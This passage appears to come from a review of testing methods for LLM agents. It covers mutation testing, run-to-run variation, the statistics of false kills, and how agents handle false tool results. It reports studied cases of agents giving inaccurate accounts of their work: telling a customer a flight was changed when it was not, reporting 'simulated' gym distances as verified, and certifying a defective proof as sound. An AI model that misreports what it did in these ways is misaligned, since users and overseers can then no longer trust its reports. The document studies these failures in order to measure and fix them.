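Rehan acknowledges that an intent among the 13% that failed the probe may be unrealistic for a particular prompt, or that the prompt may naturally resist the fault. For instance, an agent might keep checking identities because a tool description repeats the rule that the mutant removed from the main prompt. Excluding such a mutant from the score is fair because the tests had no changed behaviour to detect. But resistance to a damaged instruction is also a form of robustness, and excluding the mutant leaves evidence of it out of the score.

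A mutant can also fail the probe because the probe targets the wrong behavior or the fault rarely shows. Suppose a planted fault makes an agent reveal a customer's private data in one run out of ten. If each attempt runs the probe once, all five attempts will miss the leak 59% of the time. The mutant then leaves the denominator as though it were harmless, although a developer would want the suite to catch it.

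The excluded mutants are unlikely to be a random selection. If a test designed to trigger a fault can't do so, the general tests probably can't either, so dropping these mutants will tend to raise the score. Rehan concedes that the exclusions may overstate the quality of the tests. In this experiment, they can't have overstated it by much, because the average score for the first versions was about 96% and would have been about 83% if the tests had missed every excluded mutant.

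The gap could be wider for agents that work around faults better. More of their mutants would fail the probe, and the score would depend on the few faults too obvious or severe for the agent to overcome. The mutation score could then rise without the developer improving any tests. Listing the excluded mutants next to the score, sorted by cause as Vera-Pérez and colleagues sorted their survivors, would at least show how much of the rise came from the agent.

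## Telling a detected fault from ordinary variation between runs

Rehan's probe and the tests both depend on detecting that a mutant behaves differently from the original. That is easy for a repeatable program such as `smaller`, but an agent handling Mei Davis's return might look up her order once today and twice tomorrow without any fault in its configuration. If a tester plants a fault between those two runs, the extra lookup will be mistaken for a kill. A mutation score for an agent is therefore only as reliable as the method used to separate the effect of a fault from ordinary variation.

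### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one, so the same input should in theory produce the same output.

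In practice, a model given the same input twice often doesn't produce the same output. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Companies that serve models to many customers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can lead to a different tool call.

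Bhardwaj names further causes outside the model's arithmetic, including silent updates by the model's provider and differences in how quickly tools respond.

Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, a kill wouldn't mean what it does in conventional mutation testing. Suppose a mutant replaces "confirm" with "verify" in the shop's policy. The agent might then word its question to Davis differently, she might answer differently, and the conversation could reach the same refund through different steps. That difference would recur on every rerun, but it wouldn't show that the agent had become worse. And if the live agent runs at a higher temperature, testing it at temperature zero measures its behavior in a setting that customers never encounter.

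### Flaky tests and randomly trained networks

Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because of timing. Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, found that mutation scores varied by four percentage points on average between repeated runs, and that 9% of mutant-test pairs had an unknown status. Rerunning tests strategically reduced the number of mutants with unknown status by 79.4% across 30 projects.

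Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues have since pointed out that a mutation can itself make a test flaky. A tester therefore can't solve the problem just by setting aside the tests that are flaky on the original program.

Neural networks also differ slightly from one training run to the next, even on the same data, because each run starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. DeepCrime (2021), a mutation-testing tool for neural networks, therefore compares 20 trained copies of the original with 20 trained copies of the mutant. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference in their accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and is at least half of the typical spread between copies.

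Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, checked how consistent DeepCrime's rule is. They trained 200 copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and 200 copies of each of five mutants made by removing part of the training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 copies of the original and 20 of a mutant and applied the rule. They also compared the original with itself.

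| Training data deleted | Draws in which the rule declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None (original against itself) | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is close to the rate expected from a 5% significance threshold. The middle rows are more worrying, because two testers with the same network, data and mutant could easily reach opposite verdicts. With DeepCrime's own published copies, the rule killed the mutant that had lost 9.29% of its data and missed the one that had lost 12.38%. Tambon and colleagues propose estimating how likely a kill is instead of giving a single yes or no. This is more informative, but they used 200 trained copies of each version.

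The rule for deciding whether a mutant has been killed can matter as much as the number of repeats. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, planted faults in the training of controllers that learn by trial and error, for example to balance a pole on a moving cart. They used three rules. The first paired each mutated controller with a healthy one and counted a kill if the mutated controller earned less than 90% of the healthy one's reward in at least 80% of the pairs. The second applied a statistical test to the rewards of all 20 mutated and all 20 healthy controllers. The third compared how far the mutated controllers' rewards were from the healthy controllers' rewards with how far the healthy controllers' rewards were from each other. With one training method on the pole task, the three rules killed 7, 10 and 12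 of the same 12 mutants.

A rule that flagged everything would also kill all 12 mutants, so killing more mutants doesn't by itself make a rule better. Easily killed mutants can also inflate scores, so *muPRL* (2024), a later tool for the same kind of controller, discards mutants that fail in more than 90% of test environments. Killing them would raise the score without distinguishing good tests from bad ones.

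### False kills under a two-of-three vote

Kahani and Bagherzadeh use neither significance tests nor probabilities, but the two-of-three vote described earlier, with the original's majority trace as the reference.

This vote can kill a mutant that is equivalent to the original. Suppose a clean run matches the reference with probability 0.8. At least two of the three runs then differ from the reference with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104, which is the chance of a false kill on one test. Because a mutant is killed if it fails any test, the chance of a false kill across ten independent tests is 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 0.67.

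| Chance that a clean run matches the reference | False kill on one test | False kill on at least one of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.104 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.216 | 0.91 |

These match rates are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones for these workflows. The real rates could be high because K-Struct ignores wording, but they could also be low. In an experiment by Kraishan, clean runs of an agent agreed only 63.3% of the time.

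Ten tests per mutant is realistic, though. If each of the 403 tests ran three times on the original workflows, that accounts for 1,209 of the 29,601 runs. At three runs per test, the remaining 28,392 runs give an average of almost nine tests for each of the 1,084 mutants.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh store the reference and reuse it for every mutant of a workflow, so false kills can also cluster instead of averaging out. Suppose the original takes its usual route in 80% of runs and one other route in the remaining 20%. In about 10% of tests, most of the three reference runs will take the rarer route. Every equivalent mutant that uses such a test would then fail the comparison about 90% of the time.

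At a match rate of 0.8, chance alone could account for most of the 72% of deleted restrictions that counted as killed under K-Struct. The match rate is an assumption, so this doesn't show that chance produced those kills. False kills also can't have been quite that common for every kind of mutant, because only 45 of the 80 mutants with broken tools (56%) counted as killed under the same criterion.

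K-Safety avoids this problem because the original workflow blocks every forbidden call, so variation between runs of an unchanged copy can't produce a false kill. The smaller suites' scores on forbidden calls are therefore more trustworthy than their other scores. But few faults have such a clear sign, since only two of the fourteen operators produced any forbidden calls.

### A verdict for "not enough evidence"

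When a fault has no clear sign, the tester has to compare how often an outcome occurs. Bhardwaj replaces the usual pass or fail with three verdicts. A tester runs the agent n times on a task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate, using the Wilson formula. The verdict is Pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, Fail if it is entirely below, and Inconclusive otherwise.

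The table recalculates an example with a required rate of 0.85 and an agent that passes 90% of its runs.

| Passes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

Two hundred runs of a single task are barely enough to confirm that an agent with a 90% pass rate meets an 85% requirement. Nine passes in ten runs would give a tester very little evidence either way.

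The third verdict is an improvement for judging one agent, but it causes problems when Bhardwaj uses it to define a kill. A mutant counts as killed if the verdict, the pass rate, or the distribution of outputs or trace features changes on any single task.

An agent whose true pass rate is exactly 0.90, tested 200 times against the 0.85 requirement, needs at least 180 passes for a Pass verdict. It would get that verdict in about 56% of such 200-run tests, and nearly all the others would be Inconclusive. If the tester repeated the 200 runs on the same agent, the two verdicts would differ about half the time, and each difference would meet the definition of a kill. Bhardwaj's commentary on the definition describes a change between Pass and Fail, which would happen far less often, so a tester should use that stricter version.

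Accepting a significant difference on any one task as detection also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tasks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence on each task as the number of tasks grows. Bhardwaj adopts such a correction for judging whole suites but does not include it in the definition of a kill.

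### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.80, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² ≈ 215

runs of *each* version. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the permitted error rates and grow if the developer wants fewer errors. The second bracket measures how much the two pass rates vary by chance. Dividing by the square of the fall is what makes small regressions so expensive.

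| Pass rate falls from 0.90 to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 746 |
| 0.80 | 215 |
| 0.70 | 65 |
| 0.50 | 19 |

Bhardwaj's text gives much lower figures for the fall to 0.80, about 100 runs in the introduction and 109 in a worked example. The example cites an earlier formula in the paper, but that formula gives 190. A figure near 100 would be right for testing one version against a fixed pass rate of 0.90, where a standard one-sided test needs about 102 runs because only one pass rate is uncertain. To find out whether a mutant is worse than the original, the developer has to estimate both pass rates.

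Even with 215 runs per version, Bhardwaj's rule for declaring a regression doesn't have the claimed 90% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.10, because it also requires the *observed* fall to be at least 0.10. When the true fall is exactly 0.10, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time, so the rule misses about half of these regressions, however many runs the developer does. The proof doesn't account for this, although the chance of meeting both requirements can't exceed the chance of meeting either one. With 215 runs per version, the true fall has to be about 0.15 before the rule detects it 90% of the time. A developer who cares about falls of 0.10 should set the minimum observed fall lower, for instance at 0.05.

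Yadav's detection rule for the airline agent also requires a measured drop of at least 0.10, so it would have missed about half of all true drops of exactly that size.

### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs if the answer becomes obvious early. Bhardwaj therefore adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After every run, the tester updates a running total that measures how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one.

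If a good agent has a pass rate of 0.90 and a bad one 0.80, each pass lowers the running total by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels out almost six passes. The tester accepts the agent when the total falls to −2.25, which takes 20 passes in a row, and rejects it when the total reaches 2.89, which takes five failures in a row.

Bhardwaj states that this takes 52 runs on average if the agent is still at 0.90 and 34 if it has fallen to 0.80. The paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases, once a reversed sign in one of them is corrected. That is still nearly half fewer than the 102 runs of the fixed test.

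This saving depends on knowing the original agent's pass rate, because this version of the test compares the mutant with a fixed rate. A developer who estimated the original's rate at 0.90 from 50 runs has only a rough estimate, with an interval from 0.786 to 0.957. If the original's true rate was 0.85, the test could easily report a regression in a mutant whose true rate is also 0.85.

### What AgentAssay's 7,605 runs tested

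Bhardwaj reports 7,605 runs of five models in online shopping, customer support and coding settings, and recorded token output, duration and cost for 5,250 of them. Mistral-Large-3 produced about five times as many tokens per run as Llama-4-Maverick. One of the seven experimental configurations, with 750 runs, was for mutation analysis, but the paper reports no mutation score. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation.

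The remaining runs compared ways of making tests cheaper. Sequential testing needed 22 runs on average instead of 100, which Bhardwaj presents as a consistent 78% reduction. But the agents passed every run, so the running total moved straight to the acceptance threshold each time and the number of runs never varied. An agent with a pass rate near 0.90 would need more than twice as many runs.

Bhardwaj summarises each run's trace as a *behavioural fingerprint* of 14 numbers, rather than just a pass or a fail. The numbers cover such things as which tools the agent called, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors, and how much the run cost. A statistical test, Hotelling's T², then checks whether the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent differ by more than the normal variation within each version would explain.

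Comparing fingerprints should make better use of each run. A mutant that makes an agent call a tool twice might never change the pass rate, but it would show up in the fingerprint after a few runs. In the experiment, the reported detection power was 0.86 for fingerprints and zero for tests that used only passes and failures.

However, power is the chance of detecting a real change, and the paper doesn't state what had changed. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. If the fingerprints came from two sets of runs of the same agent, the reported power of 0.86 would be the false alarm rate. Readers can't interpret the result without knowing how often the method flags an agent compared with itself. The paper also gives two values for the power, 0.86 in the main table and 0.79 in a figure caption.

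The last claim is a saving of 100%, which Bhardwaj achieves by analysing stored traces without any new runs. Stored traces can show that an agent broke a rule in the past, but not what it will do after it is changed. Bhardwaj acknowledges this limit in the paper's theorem on stored traces.

Fingerprints could still help decide where to look more closely, but they are weak as a grade because they detect any kind of change. An agent that starts giving Davis shorter answers, or looks up her order once instead of twice, would have a different fingerprint and might be better than before.

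### What a mutation score costs

The number of runs in a mutation experiment is roughly

mutants × tests per mutant × repeats.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh needed just under 30,000 runs with three repeats. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on every test would have required 215 repeats, or about 2.1 million runs. At the 15 cents a run that Bhardwaj assumes for a customer-support agent, the cost would rise from about $4,400 to about $318,000.

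A fault that breaks a task almost every time shows up in a handful of runs, so sequential testing would stop early on such mutants. Bhardwaj also suggests using only the most effective mutation operators. Keeping 30% of the operators and halving the remaining runs by stopping early would cut the total number of runs by 85%. But the score would cover only the kinds of fault that the tester kept, so it wouldn't be comparable with a score from the full set.

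More runs per fault therefore make the most sense for a short list of faults that would matter in practice, such as an agent that stops asking for confirmation. A tester surveying a thousand mutants will usually have to accept a rougher rule for deciding which ones were detected, and measure how often that rule is wrong.

### Testing the original against itself

Measuring ordinary variation takes few extra runs. The experiment by Kahani and Bagherzadeh lacked this control, but running each test three more times on the unchanged workflow would have added only about 1,200 runs, or 4%.

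The tester can then correct the score. Let f be the share of unchanged copies that the suite kills, K the share of mutants it kills, and d the share it would kill without any help from chance. Some of the mutants that it would otherwise have missed die by accident, so

K = d + (1 − d) × f, which gives d = (K − f) / (1 − f).

A suite that kills 72% of mutants and 25% of unchanged copies has a corrected score of 63%. A suite that kills the same share of mutants but 67% of unchanged copies has a corrected score of only 15%. Without the control, both would score 72%. The formula assumes that accidental kills are as common among the mutants as among the copies, so the copies have to go through the same number of tests as the mutants.

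A mutant may make an agent more erratic without changing what it usually does. Parry and colleagues found a similar effect in software tests, which mutations can make flaky. Such a mutant will differ from the reference more often than an unchanged copy does. The control handles this correctly because the fault causes the extra variation.

The rule that compared healthy controllers with each other, which killed all 12 mutants in the pole-balancing task, includes this kind of control in its criterion for a kill. However, it misses moderate faults when the healthy versions differ a lot among themselves, and the same limit applies to agents. Tambon and colleagues give this as the likely reason their rule missed a mutant with noisy rewards in a harder task, landing a spacecraft, although 60% of the individual pairs had shown a clear loss.

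### Replacing the model with scripted replies

A tester can also remove the variation by replacing the model with a *mock*, a scripted stand-in of the kind developers already use to test harness code. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The harness records each step it takes, and the test compares the record with the expected steps. The engineers had found that a live model could need many attempts before it called a particular tool, whereas a mock calls it every time.

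For the Davis task, the scripted model could request `return_delivered_order_items`, and the test could require the harness to run that function exactly once. If a mutant makes the harness run it twice, one run is enough to show that the test kills the mutant. The tester doesn't need repeats, significance tests or control runs, and pays nothing for the model.

Kohl and colleagues recommend the mix of tests common in conventional software: many cheap tests of single components, fewer tests of how components work together, and a few tests of the complete system. For an agent, this would reserve expensive live runs for faults that only a live model can reveal.

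Those include most faults in the agent configuration. A mock might catch a deleted tool, because the scripted call to it would fail, but the test wouldn't show whether the real model would have found another way to help the customer. If a mutant deletes the policy sentence that requires Davis's confirmation, the mock will return the same replies, because they don't depend on the policy.

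## What an agent's error after a false tool result shows

Showing how a real model responds to a false tool result takes live runs, which are harder to interpret than runs with a scripted model. Suppose the order lookup returns the wrong price for Mei Davis's water bottle, and the agent tells her the wrong saving. The agent might have made a mistake on this task even with a working lookup, or it might have had no way to know the price was wrong. Before counting the run as evidence of poor robustness, an experimenter needs to know how the same agent performs without the fault and what information it had received when it made the mistake.

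### The same agent without the fault

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. In each task, a user makes a series of requests, for example about a trading account or a car. Of the 1,920 trials, 384 were clean runs. In each of the others, the harness tried to inject one of four faults. Three were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth, a silent fault, replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

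| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Final state matched a separate clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent fault | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem after 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones, but they also reported one in 26.8% of clean runs, where the tool call had worked. If such false reports are equally common when a fault is present, the formula that corrects a mutation score for false kills also applies to silent faults. Under that assumption, agents caught (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or about 44%, of the silent faults.

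The clean runs matter even more for the last column, because two clean runs of the same model on the same task reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time. After a silent fault, the agent reached the same final state as in a clean run 60.4% of the time, 2.9 percentage points below that baseline. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery relative to the baseline.

This doesn't prove that the other faults were harmless. With only 24 tasks, the 95% interval for the clean figure runs from 53% to 73%, so a moderate effect could go undetected. Clean runs matched 84% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, but only 42% of the time for three of the other models. If a model's clean runs rarely match each other, this measure can hardly detect the effect of a fault.

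Even the result for the missing tool is hard to interpret. Kraishan writes that each fault occurs once and that later calls work normally, but also attributes this result to the loss of a capability that no retry can restore. If the tool stayed missing, some tasks may have been impossible to finish, and we could learn nothing about the agent from those failures.

### Noticing, replanning and recovering

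An agent that never notices a fault and one that notices it but finds no way around it both score zero on a plain success rate. Kraishan therefore measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately, and measured recovery by comparing the final state with that of a clean run.

To judge whether the agent had noticed a fault, a language model read one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, the model agreed with the hand coding 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An earlier version of the coding also tried to identify agents that saw an anomaly and explained it away, but agreement was too low for it to be usable (a kappa of 0.47).

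A judge who reads only an agent's messages to the user would count an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it as not having noticed. This could be a serious gap, judging by *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models received false results from web searches, from a second language model that summarised documents, and from a program that did arithmetic. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning. When they gave the false arithmetic result as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs and had contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result warned the user.

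The same gap makes one of Kraishan's more surprising findings uncertain. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a related model that doesn't reason at length. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered about equally often. Kraishan concludes that the reasoning models act more and notice less. But they may have noticed some problems while reasoning and left them out of what they wrote afterwards.

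The measure of replanning has a different weakness, which is that more replanning is not always better. It records whether the agent's next action uses a different tool or different arguments from the call that failed. After a single timeout, the best response is usually to repeat the same call, which counts as no replanning. After a silent fault, an agent that suspects nothing goes on to its next step, which counts as replanning.

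Recovery depends only on the state of the environment. An agent that reads a false fuel level and reports it to the driver leaves that state unchanged, so it can count as recovered.

These limits make it less puzzling that noticing a problem hardly seemed to help. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Part of the reason is that silent faults are the hardest to notice and seldom change the final state. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent had noticed. Once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

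Kraishan also asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models reported 59.6% of silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Instructions helped more in other experiments. When Yang and colleagues asked their agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the rate at which they repeated false results fell from 40% to 30% for arithmetic, but only from 75% to 70% for web searches. The warning in ToolMaze's prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal, but the warning also included instructions on when to stop. A general request to be careful may help less than an instruction to take a specific action.

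### Evidence that never reached the agent

An agent that believes a false tool result may or may not have had a reason to doubt it. *SSCBench* examines this with airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In one task, a customer asks to change a flight. The injector blocks the update, so the reservation stays the same, but the tool still returns its usual success message. The agent can discover the failure by calling the tool that displays the reservation.

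In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed before it reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false statement. Both runs count equally toward a plain failure rate, but the agent ignored available evidence only in the second.

*SSCBench* calls an observation *valid counterevidence* to a false result if it meets five conditions:

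- Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false result.
- It concerns the same thing, here the same reservation.
- It concerns the same state or request, so a copy of the reservation from before the attempted change doesn't count.
- The injector hasn't altered it to agree with the false result.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the false result.

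The next step is to find two points in the trajectory. The counterevidence *arrives* at the step by which all of it has entered the model's input. The *first use* is the first message or action, after the fault, that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. Telling the customer about the new flight is a use, but reading the reservation to check it isn't. The evidence is timely if it arrives before the first use. Every case in the benchmark has at least one permitted sequence of calls that would have produced timely evidence, so the agent could always have seen it in time.

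An agent *adopts* the falsehood by treating it as true at any point. Five models handled the blocked flight change in 141 runs. The table shows when the models received the unchanged reservation.

| Model | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
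| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs in which the agent adopted the falsehood | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the falsehood in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72%. That figure overstates how often they ignored evidence, because 84 of the runs contained no timely evidence, and agents adopted the falsehood in all 84. When the evidence did arrive in time, agents adopted the falsehood in 17 of 57 runs, or 30%.

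Whether an agent saw the unchanged reservation affects how the models compare. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the false claim in all 30 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in only one of 29, so Luna looks far better at handling false confirmations. But V4 Pro never saw the reservation, so its 30 failures don't show how it would have responded to that evidence. DeepSeek Flash usually did check, yet it accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent had the evidence and still made the false claim.

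Agents that read the reservation may also be more careful in other ways, so the table alone can't show that reading it prevented the error. A paired experiment with the two DeepSeek models gives better evidence. The models adopted the false confirmation in 47 of 56 runs when the reservation was accurate, and in all 56 when it was altered to agree with the confirmation. The true record had therefore prevented the error in the other nine runs.

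The interface normally included a cue to read the reservation back, and whether agents checked the reservation at all depended heavily on this cue. *SSCBench* compares 115 matched pairs of runs with and without it, using every model except Terra.

| | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reread the reservation | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the falsehood | 76 | 115 |

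Even Luna, which had always checked in time, no longer did so without the cue. Its good record depended on both the model and the interface.

### Failing to look and ignoring what was seen

One could reasonably reply that failing to check is itself a weakness. The customer receives the same false assurance whether or not the agent saw the reservation, and one more tool call would have revealed the truth. People who book flights for others are expected to check that the booking went through.

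Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) build this view into their scoring in *From Evidence to Action*. In one task, an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge fails if it issues the refund before establishing that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, even if both turn out to be true. They tested five models, each in two harnesses. In tasks that called for a single action, between 37% and 67% of the runs in which an agent acted were premature in this sense. Agents mostly went wrong before acting in these tasks. Once an agent had collected the required evidence, its action was correct at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness.

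The argument is weaker for the blocked flight change. There the agent relied on the tool that reports whether an update succeeded, and according to the tool's description, a success message meant the change was saved. An agent that distrusts such messages needs an extra call after every update, which may be sensible for a flight but wasteful for a seat preference. A developer can also put the check in the harness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a component that reads the relevant record after each action and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". With such a harness, there is little reason to fault the model for not checking.

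Failing to look for evidence and ignoring it are therefore separate failures, and each rate needs its own denominator. In the flight experiment, agents obtained timely evidence in 57 of the 141 runs in which they could have (40%). They ignored it in 17 of those 57 (30%). A developer who sees only the overall adoption rate of 72% can't tell which problem to fix.

The fixes do differ. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching a collection of texts. Some agents saw only the short extracts in the search results and answered without opening a passage. Others opened a passage with relevant evidence and still answered wrongly. Of 3,807 wrong answers, only 11% to 13% showed both insufficient reading and an error after reading relevant evidence. Roh and Han then had the harness reject any answer given before the agent had opened a passage.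 On questions where the agent had previously opened none, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, with no change to the model. This rule can't help an agent that already reads the evidence and disregards it.

An agent can also investigate and find nothing useful. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) counts this separately from never investigating and from failing to apply what the agent found. It would be unfair to fault an agent for finding nothing if it tried every available source.

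Agents sometimes ignore evidence they already have. The clearest example in *SSCBench* is a fault that moves a customer's return flight to a date before the outbound flight. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs, even though the same tool result showed both flight dates. The contradiction alone doesn't reveal which date is wrong, but an agent that noticed it could have asked the customer.

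The same thing happens without injected faults. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample excludes runs that succeeded thanks to such evidence, so these figures don't measure how often agents ignore it in general. Wang and colleagues also haven't checked the annotations against human judgement.

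*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failures on a different set of tasks and likewise found that agents ignored evidence more often than they failed to look for it. In 21 cases, the agent's own test had printed the violation and the agent never fixed it, while in 5 the agent never ran the decisive test. Agents can also ignore useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environment. In over 90% of attempts at one benchmark, agents saw a description of a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. This is weaker evidence of inattention than a missed contradiction, because an agent might have good reasons not to use a leaked solution.

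These studies can establish only that the evidence was in the model's input, so even the word "seen" needs some care. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that received a mathematical proof with one defective step and certified the proof as sound. In their reports, the agents restated the step in its correct form, as if they had read the version they expected instead of the one in the file.

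### What the model already knew

*SSCBench* counts only information delivered during the task as counterevidence. A model may also have reason to doubt a result because it already knows the answer. Yang and colleagues control for this by first asking each question three times without tools. They then calculate how often a false tool result displaces an answer the model got right at least twice.

Web search results with plausible errors displaced correct answers 56% of the time, and false arithmetic results did so 34% of the time. For example, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Even on questions whose answers never change, false results displaced more than half of the correct answers. A model often should prefer a search result to its own memory because the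 world changes after its training ends, but that reason doesn't apply to these questions.

### After the first mistake

An agent that has made a false claim can still withdraw it. In 27 runs, the agent received the unchanged reservation only after telling the customer about the new flight, and in 26 of them it no longer stood by the claim at the end. When the agent had received the unchanged reservation first and made the claim anyway, it still stood by the claim at the end in 14 of 17 runs.

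Grading only the agent's final position would count those 26 runs as successes, although the customer had already received a false assurance and might have acted on it. *SSCBench* therefore recommends reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error and whether it later changed its position. Checking whether the agent also repaired the consequences requires evidence about the reservation itself, because an agent can apologise for a mistake without making the change that the customer asked for.

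### Locating the first error automatically

All these distinctions depend on the order of events in a trajectory, which people can establish reliably. When three reviewers independently marked the step at which an agent first relied on the falsehood, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 runs. But reading thousands of trajectories is slow, so *SSCBench* also tests whether existing automated methods can establish the order.

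The methods did poorly at finding the exact step of the first error. On 88 runs in which the reviewers had located that error, the best method, AgentRx, found the step 51% of the time. AgentRx is a tool for diagnosing agent failures, adapted for this test and given information about how the injected fault could be contradicted. A language model found the step 49% of the time with the same information and 34% without it. A method that looks for violations of rules learned from clean database records raised an alarm in 74 of the 88 runs but never at the exact step, though it was often only one step off. An error of one step can make it seem that the agent ignored evidence that actually came too late.

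The methods also tended to report that an agent had relied on a fault when the fault was merely present. When the agent had not adopted the falsehood and the method gave a verdict, AgentRx wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs, and the better-informed language model did so in 16 of 20. An experimenter using these methods would blame many agents that had handled the fault correctly.

AgentRx also missed adoptions, mainly when the counterevidence never arrived. It identified 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence arrived in time and 90% when it arrived late, but only 9% when it never arrived, presumably because such a trajectory contains nothing that contradicts the false result. Adoptions without any counterevidence made up more than half of all adoptions in the flight experiment.

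The benchmark's own labelling procedure did much better. It collects every later reference to the affected fact, then interprets each one using rules written for that fault. It agreed with the reviewers on the exact step in 75 of the 79 runs where both located a first error. Experimenters can therefore automate the labelling if they prepare the procedure for each fault, but a general-purpose diagnosis tool isn't yet a substitute.

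### The same error in a different place

Even when an agent has seen an error message, a bad response may be partly due to how the harness presented the message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tests 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on errors that call for different responses. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the argument after an error that names an invalid one, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

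Five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases when the error message stayed in the tool result, as it normally does. The same five nearly always responded correctly when the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's request.

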